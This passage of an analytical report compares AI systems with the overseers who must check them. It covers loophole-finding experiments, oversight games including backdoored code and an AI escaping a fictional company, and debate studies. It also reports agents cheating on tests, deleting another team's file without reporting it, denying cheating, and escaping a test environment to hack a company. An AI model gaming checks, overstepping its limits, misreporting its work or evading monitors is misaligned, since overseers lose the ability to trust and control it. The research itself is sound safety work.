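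Changes to the training method had little effect either. In three of the real cases, the model found 70% of the loopholes with ordinary training. The best of several adjustments, which made its writing less varied, reduced this to 57%. In one of the three, a tax case about multinational companies shifting profits between countries, the model found 80% of the loopholes with ordinary training and between 60% and 100% with the adjustments. With so few cases, most of these differences could be chance.

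The model often refused when Liu and colleagues bluntly told it to hack a system, but almost never when the task was to score as many points as possible, even though the resulting plans used the same kinds of loophole. A filter that checks requests for bad intentions will therefore miss cases where the model exploits loopholes without being told to.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It did well on plans that contained obvious legal or ethical language, but badly when the exploit depended on a vague procedure or on how two institutions' rules interact, as many tax shelters do. A person checking the plans with this model's help would have missed most of the exploits.

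### A hundred rounds of patches

In SocioHack, the authorities respond to a loophole after one round, far faster than any legislature. Liu and colleagues extended five of the real cases from 10 rounds to 100 to see whether the model would run out of loopholes.

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 (the start) |
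| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 |

The AI kept finding new loopholes to the end. But the scores peaked early in most cases, as one would expect if a searcher finds the most valuable loopholes first. The total of 219 loopholes exaggerates the damage, because many of the later ones were worth less.

Many of the later loopholes also repeated earlier ones in different words. Gemini's patches tended to forbid the particular wording or scoring trick that a plan had used, so the model could keep the method and reword it to comply. A better drafter might have closed several of these loopholes with one rule, so the count partly reflects how weak the patches were.

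The patches did have an effect. In the last round, the pass rate (apparently the share of plans that broke none of the accumulated rules) was zero in four of the five cases and 17%, or one plan in six, for airline tickets. Nobody measured how the patches affected honest users, but 54 extra rules about airline tickets would presumably stop some legitimate travel too.

### Skill, speed and scale in the experiments

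The AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were clearly less skilled than a specialist. Given the right provisions, they wrote a working scheme less than a third of the time, and unlike the human experts, they couldn't reliably tell a working scheme from a broken one. These experiments therefore give no example of an AI whose schemes an expert could not understand. The results probably underestimate current models, but nobody has measured by how much. Nobody has given tax lawyers the same 36 prompts under the same conditions either, so the difference can't be expressed as a rating.

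None of the experiments timed the AI against a human adviser. A language model can write a scheme in minutes, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that an expert had to do slow legal research to judge an unfamiliar one. Checking is therefore the slowest step, and an adviser who uses AI can't get much faster without a better way to check schemes or a willingness to sell ones that may not work.

SocioHack may make AI look faster at finding loopholes than it is, because the model had probably read the relevant legal history beforehand. In the drug-patent case, the model went through decades of that history in a few rounds. Its early discoveries followed the order of real reforms, beginning with a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. Later discoveries corresponded to reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. A fairer test would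 use a model trained only on text from before 1984, when Congress passed the original law.

The evidence is strongest on scale. A small, freely available model found half of the known loopholes just by writing 60 plans, and longer runs kept finding more. Anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies. The overseer was also furthest behind on scale in the American tax records. The earlier calculation about open loopholes shows why finding them faster would matter even if each scheme were mediocre, and schemes that don't work still take up auditors' time.

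## Experiments that vary the gap between overseer and overseen

The tax experiments tested how well AI finds loopholes, but not how well a weaker overseer could stop it. Measuring that requires many pairs of gamer and overseer, some close in ability and some far apart, working under the same rules. Nobody can arrange this with tax advisers and inspectors, but it is much easier with language models, which come at many levels of ability and can each play either role.

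### Oversight as a game

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger AI system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well these methods work as the overseen system grows more capable relative to its overseer. It treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who is the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to get something past the Guard. Fourteen language models played both roles against one another, nearly all of them in every game. The results gave each model two ratings on the scale used for chess players, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight.

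Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate another chess-style rating for each model. The 14 models ranged from 1103, for a small version of Meta's Llama, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT. These ratings partly reflect which style of answer people like, so they are a rough guide to intelligence.

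The study's central idea is a three-part curve that links general ability, g, to a model's rating at a particular game, E.

- Below some level g₁, E stays at its minimum. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, E rises in a straight line, E = E_min + α(g − g₁). The slope α is the number of points of game rating that each point of general ability adds.
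- Above g₂, E stops rising, because the game has no headroom left, as in noughts and crosses.

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a version of Nim. Two players take turns counting upwards, adding between one and four each time, and whoever says "21" wins. The starting player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16, because the next of these numbers is within reach whatever the opponent adds. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted shape, though some of the weaker models strayed from it. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning method. Nim is a favourable test, however, because it has a perfect strategy that is simple to state.

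### What a 400-point gap does

The four oversight games were harder. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly killing them, and vote one player out each day. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a Guard picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides who won.

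| Game | As general ability rises, the overseer's rating | As general ability rises, the overseen model's rating | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | barely rises | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

None of the 14 models played across a 400-point gap, because the strongest was only 274 points above the weakest. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates by extending the straight lines beyond the data. The rates also assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models, with however many steps help most.

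A judge in Debate can be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so although its result looks the best, it may not be. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games, which seems wrong for Mafia. Suppose the killer has killed once, leaving five players, and the group removes a random player each day. It catches the killer on the first day with probability 1/5 and otherwise on the second with probability 1/3, for a total of 47%. Villagers who win 13.5% of the time would therefore do better by drawing lots. Perhaps a much cleverer liar can persuade the group to vote against innocent players, or perhaps the straight lines are wrong so far from the data.

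The same gap in general ability gives different results partly because the slopes differ. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini with equal general ability each win half their games, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability.

| Slope of the Houdini's line | Lead in the game | Guard still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 points | 24% |
| 1 | 400 points | 9% |
| 2 | 800 points | 1% |

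The rules of a game can also favour one side. In Wargames, Houdinis with more general ability hardly played any better, so a Guard that loses to a much stronger Houdini would do about as badly against one of its own level. The 9.4% in Wargames therefore reflects the game's difficulty for Guards more than the gap. Backdoor Code favoured the Guards, and even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, but each working flaw was no harder to spot than one from a weaker model. The stronger models were better at ordinary programming, not at deception.

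### Overseeing in steps

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, a chain of overseers might cover it. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the model that needs overseeing. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Engels and colleagues' formula produces these results for a game in which both slopes are 1, the rules give the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the target is 800 points above the first overseer.

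| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Each check succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail, so the best chain here has four steps. Engels and colleagues prove that when the slopes are 1 and the game favors neither side, a single step is better than a chain. In this example, a single step without the Guard's advantage would succeed 1% of the time.

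In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. Chains did not overcome very large gaps. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a summary by the same researchers, puts success close to zero at gaps above about 1,000 points, although in the full paper Debate levels off near 50%.

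The calculation assumes the checks are independent, which may be optimistic. If an early overseer wrongly passes a hostile system, that system carries out the next check. Oversight may also have to succeed repeatedly. An overseer with a 90% chance of keeping control each year has about a 48% chance of keeping it for seven years.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker overseer may have to train a stronger system as well as catch it out. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included. The strong models did better than the weaker ones but did not reach their full ability when the training was simple, according to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It is possible because the strong model already has a good deal of knowledge, which training on the weak answers can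 bring out without making it copy every error.

The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*. If a teacher scores 60% and its student would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A student that scores 70% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered 0.5 of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters teach one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

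That is a large improvement, but only on small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also gamed the task by finding ways to score well on maths and coding questions without using the weak teacher. A student that makes honest use of poor teaching is also an easier case than a Houdini, because it is not trying to mislead anyone.

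### Debate with a weaker judge

In theory, debate lets a weak judge decide between two strong experts. Two groups tested this with language models in 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything and found weak effects or none, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Some of the benefit Khan's group found may therefore have come from passing on facts rather than helping the judge to reason. Making the debaters stronger raised a judge's accuracy only modestly, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026).

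Elasky and colleagues used newer models and gave the judge all the information. A strong model answered a question and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score on a 100-point scale that rewards recognising both right and wrong answers.

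| Strong model and weaker judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

(The gain in the last row fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The first two pairs solved logic puzzles and the others wrote code, so their solve rates are not strictly comparable.)

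The size of the gap doesn't predict the benefit well. Debate helped the two pairs that were furthest apart and also one of the closest. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic had no such advantage and seems to have made the judge check less. In a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic and 16 to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

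These tests used finished models. Training adds another danger, because a model rewarded by a weak judge has thousands of chances to learn the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the model's rewards kept rising. With a critic added, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak.

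The size of the gap mattered, since an even weaker judge gave in sooner. An extra round of debate made up for that, which suggests that a better procedure can partly replace a better judge. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critiques, because the critic otherwise won almost every debate.

These judges were all AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Questioning a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. Combining the votes of several judges and giving confident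 ones more weight brought accuracy to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the AI judges, because they mostly had the right answer beforehand and so had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

### People overseeing coding agents

Overseers can also fail at checks that are within their ability. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had planted the defects, so the agent was not trying to outwit anyone.

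Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence much more accurate, although their success rate rose from 28% to 51%.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed it, and in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed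 half of the hidden defects that came straight after one, and one in 11 when a correct program came in between. (Only six people were in the second group.)

Skill did matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But even the advanced programmers missed 43%, although the programs were short and they could read and test them. Some of the American audits that ended with no change may be similar failures, in which the auditor could have found the problem but looked in the wrong place.

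Confidence is sometimes a useful sign of accuracy. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of the most confident. The judges had just read the case against each answer, while the programmers mostly saw signs that nothing was wrong.

Similarly, Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found no clear relation between the general ability of nine AI monitors and how far their performance fell short of what was possible with the evidence they had, though a sample that small would reveal only a large effect.

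### Where a human regulator would stand

Nobody can yet say how many points a tax inspector is behind a tax adviser, or how many points either is behind a leading AI system, though both figures would be useful.

One obstacle is that people do not have Chatbot Arena ratings. To get one, a tax inspector would have to answer questions about subjects such as poetry, cooking and Python, and would probably do badly for reasons unrelated to their skill at tax. Inspectors also have no rating as Guards, because they have not played the four oversight games against language models.

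We can't work out a rating from the success rates in other studies either. The chess formula would rate Carro and colleagues' human judges, who succeeded 57.6% of the time, about 53 points above Claude Opus 4.5, but it would also rate a tossed coin equal to the model. HMRC's court record was misleading in a similar way.

Even a reliable figure for general ability would not be enough to predict how a tax auditor would do, because success rates at a 400-point gap ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across the games. Tax enforcement partly resembles some of them, since an auditor inspects a finished return for a hidden flaw, as in Backdoor Code, and a judge hears two opposing sides, as in Debate. But to make the prediction, we would still need the slopes and starting points for tax itself.

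A regulator also has advantages that the Guards lacked, such as years to examine a tax return, or actual defaults to compare with a bank's forecasts. These improve the overseer's chances even though the overseer is no more capable. But a real overseer also has far more to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

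A contest with planted tax schemes could measure inspectors and language models on the same scale if both had the same time limit. Human advisers would write some of the schemes and AI systems the rest, so the results would show both the gap between inspectors and advisers and the gap between inspectors and AI. The contest need not be very expensive. If checking a scheme took nine hours, the shortest time Blair-Stanek and colleagues' experts needed to reconstruct one, one inspector could do 100 checks in about five months.

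## How large the AI gap is now and is forecast to become

Nobody has yet tested AI directly against its overseers, so we have to estimate the gap from other evidence. AI now outperforms every human in parts of mathematics. In tax and law, its scores range from excellent to very poor, depending on the task and how strictly examiners mark the answers.

### Problems that no human had solved

In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Many other results in computer science depended on this assumption. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question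 about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces.

No human had found the refutation, but specialists still understood it quickly. It came with a proof that a computer could check line by line, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Tax schemes are harder to judge because a tax return does not set out every step as a proof does.

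### Tax and legal work

Working out a tax bill is close to a solved problem for AI. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately AI models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 households. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the best of 46 models on the American cases, got the exact amount 95.0% of the time, for less than three cents per household. But a model that made independent errors at that rate would get 18 amounts in a row right only about 40% of the time.

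Professional tax work often involves long chains of such steps, and clients' records are messy. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives AI agents 50 assignments written by tax experts, with a median of 30 files each. In one, a client believes his company operates only in Alabama, but a log of work crews shows them in five states. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the experts' criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8% of its attempts.

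In another assignment, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Up to $250,000 of her gain is tax-free if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. OpenAI's Astra correctly concluded that both dates qualify. None of its five answers warned that she would lose the exemption if the sale were delayed past August 2027, while every answer from Anthropic's Opus did.

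The 10.8% is hard to interpret because an answer that meets 94% of the criteria still fails, and a busy human adviser might fail often too. Scores depend heavily on the standard. The same model scores 75.5% on long tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, while the best model scores only 12% on Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a deliberately difficult test that includes law, finance and trading.

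Comparisons with people are more useful, but their results are mixed. *TaxReasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) compared models with humans on tax calculations. Even the best models did significantly worse than the humans, mostly because they lacked specialised knowledge or failed to find the right rule. The newest models on PolicyBench came out later, so this result may be out of date.

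Law professors preferred AI's answers to those of their colleagues in an experiment described in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Sixteen professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. They chose the AI's answer 75% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 190 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The professors may have been rewarding fluent writing, but they also flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students and only 3.5% of the AI's, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The AI systems tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, are no longer among the strongest.

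Designing a tax shelter takes more than explaining contract law to a student, and AI still does worse on whole jobs than on single questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

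AI is therefore probably still worse at tax planning than a good specialist, mainly because it is unreliable. Unreliability is less of a handicap for someone gaming the rules, who needs only one scheme to work, than for an overseer, who has to catch most of them.

### How far ahead a chess engine is

Chess gives an idea of how large a lead in skill can become. A strong amateur has a rating of about 2,000 and a world champion about 2,800. The best chess program, Stockfish, has a rating of roughly 3,650 on the lists that computer-chess enthusiasts keep. The program is therefore about as far ahead of the champion as the champion is ahead of the amateur. By the rating formula, the odds are about 100 to 1 in the champion's favour against the amateur, and somewhat longer in the program's favour against the champion. (The second gap is less certain, because programs earn their ratings against other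 programs and rarely play people.)

IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, so this lead has grown by about 30 points a year since then.

A modest handicap can offset much of such a lead. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one. A tax authority also starts with advantages, such as the power to demand records.

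Tax planning may leave less room for greater skill to help than chess does. Suppose a company owes $100 million and a good adviser can legally save it $60 million. A perfect adviser could save it only $40 million more, or somewhat more if the law pays refunds. Banks face a similar limit, since they cannot report a default probability below zero. A tax scheme must also hold up in court, and no amount of skill can make a judge's decision fully predictable.

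There is probably more room to improve at hiding a scheme than at reducing a client's tax, because hiding is a contest against an auditor. A superhuman tax planner might therefore save each client only a little more than the best human does, but be much better at avoiding detection. It could also serve millions of people who can't afford a good adviser today.

### Speed

A computer-checked proof is a good test of speed because faulty work doesn't pass the check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer can check. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

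The agents translated 625 pages a day. In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished the same kind of translation for a 255-page piece of the classification, after six years of work. The agents' daily rate was about 5,000 times the team's. Part of this difference comes from the number of agents, but if there were 50, each one was still about 100 times as fast as Gonthier's whole team. The ratio overstates the AI's advantage, because his team also had to build much of the groundwork that later projects can reuse.

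The accounting firm KPMG wrote a 100-page prompt for an AI agent called TaxBot, according to Slashdot's *KPMG Wrote 100-Page Prompt To Build Agentic TaxBot* (2025). An employee enters four or five pieces of information, and the agent searches the firm's documents and the Australian tax code, then drafts a 25-page report. KPMG says the advice now takes a day to prepare instead of two weeks.

A reader who claimed to be a tax attorney familiar with KPMG disputed the two-week figure and wrote that the slow part is usually establishing the facts of a deal. If that is right, the agent speeds up the whole job much less than it speeds up the drafting. For example, if fact-finding takes four weeks and drafting takes two, cutting the drafting to a day shortens the job from 42 days to 29, which makes it less than 1.5 times as fast.

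AI is also still getting faster. The accounting start-up Basis found that GPT-6 Astra completed a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took, according to *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, a customer story on the website of OpenAI, which sells both models and released them eight weeks apart. People are already far slower than AI at answering single questions. Claude Fable 5, which leads Vals AI's *LegalBench* with 88.56%, takes about nine seconds to respond.

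These speeds matter most in comparison with the overseer's. The courts took eight years to rule on the Son-of-BOSS shelter. In that time, an adviser who needs two weeks for each draft could write about 200, one after another, and one who needs a day could write about 2,900. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that human institutions may not speed up along with AI. It predicts that AI will produce more work that needs review in the same amount of time, but adds that AI could also make reviewing take less effort.

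### Scale

A firm that wants another tax adviser has to recruit someone who has trained for years. An AI model is a large file of numbers, so once a company has trained one, it can load the file onto many machines. Each copy works on its own task at any hour. The main limit is the supply of computing power.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If each of them used one copy for ten minutes a week, about 800,000 copies would be running at any moment. That is some 27 times the nearly 30,000 people the IRS had in examination and collection in 2019, only some of whom were revenue agents. The estimate is rough because the ten minutes is a guess, and most of those copies would be doing something other than looking for tax loopholes.

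Small groups can run large numbers of agents too. One experiment on cheating, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), used 20,111 AI agents, though each may have worked only briefly. At PolicyBench's price for GPT-6 Sol, the $150,000 assumed earlier as a revenue agent's salary would pay for tax and benefit calculations for about 5.6 million households.

Copies of one model are less useful than the same number of different people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Astra missed Anna's deadline in all five attempts, so another thousand copies would probably have missed it too. Adding copies helps most with tasks that a model sometimes gets right and whose results are easy to check.

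Tax authorities can rent the same copies, but they would still need people or courts to act on what the copies found.

### What forecasters expect

The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones.

A *superhuman AI researcher* is a system that an AI company would rather use on its own than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35 to 65% chance that a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Only the second milestone directly concerns tax, and such a system would also be a better tax inspector than any human.

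The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

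| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Fit the group's own model to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, since most rely on reports from one company's staff or on METR's estimate. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed badly. Three months before, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the same group, had reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. A forecast that moves so far in three months could move back, but the error is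 hardly reassuring, because the model had underestimated how fast AI was progressing.

Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect major advances soon, but they are forecasting different things. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

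Shane Legg's forecast is for a less capable system, *minimal AGI*, which can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. In November, Digg reported that he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A typical person is much worse at tax than a revenue agent, so a system could meet this definition without being more skilled than tax inspectors. It would still be much faster than they are, and a company could run a great many copies. The AI Futures Project makes a far bolder forecast, giving odds of up to 65% that a system that beats the best experts at nearly everything will arrive by the same date.

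### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much smaller gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave AI a lot of room to do better. In many tasks, they argue, trained people are already close to the best possible performance because the outcome depends partly on chance. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it.

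Parts of tax and banking fit this description. Nobody can reliably predict which firms will default next year, and the German banks gained from the level of risk they chose to report, not from unusually good forecasts. Mathematics, however, turned out to have plenty of room for improvement. The argument also applies mainly to skill, since an AI adviser no better than the best human could still overwhelm a tax authority if it worked 14 times as fast and clients could hire any number of copies. Slow adoption would delay this, but tax advisers have a strong incentive to adopt AI quickly, as KPMG already has.

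Google DeepMind's experience gives some support to the cautious view. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure counts changes, not hours, so a change that needed one sentence of guidance may count the same as one that needed a day's work. Still, it shows that AI can be very good at writing code and depend on people to finish a product. METR's estimate concerned a different company, so it and DeepMind's report could both be right.

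### Being able to game the rules and choosing to

A wide gap in capability is dangerous only if the stronger party uses it to game the rules. Tax advisers are paid to do this, but an AI system may not be inclined to, and the most capable systems are not always the ones that do it most.

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, and Gray Swan ran each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

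| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, both had low rates of cheating. The seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, so how a developer trains its models seems to matter a good deal. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating per million tasks.

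The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked. The tests predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

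How often a model cheats also depends on what it sees others do. In Vaid's experiments, six leading models worked on tasks in teams, with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated.

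On new problems, 70% of the agents that had seen cheating succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. American partnerships also seem to copy peers who have cut their tax by breaking the rules. Among AI agents, though, this copying could happen within hours, so a low cheating rate measured on agents working alone may not hold when thousands work together.

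The table sets the human gap beside the AI gap. "Measured" includes figures that companies report about themselves.

| | Advisers and banks compared with regulators | AI compared with human overseers in late 2026 | AI in the next few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Modest lead for advisers (inferred); the US government won 61% of Supreme Court cases alleging corporate tax abuse (measured) | Ahead of the best humans on some mathematical problems (measured); probably behind specialists in tax planning (inferred) | 35 to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (forecast) |
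| Speed | For one tax shelter, about one year from first use to an official notice and eight to a court ruling (measured) | Tax advice drafted about 14 times as fast as by people (measured); mathematical proofs formalised thousands of times as fast (inferred) | Faster AI progress once AI can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 (forecast) |
| Scale | 54 audits among 20,052 large partnerships for 2019 (measured) | About 800,000 copies of one company's AI at work at any moment, against nearly 30,000 IRS enforcement staff (inferred) | More copies as computing power grows (forecast) |

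## Which checks on human gamers would still work on AI

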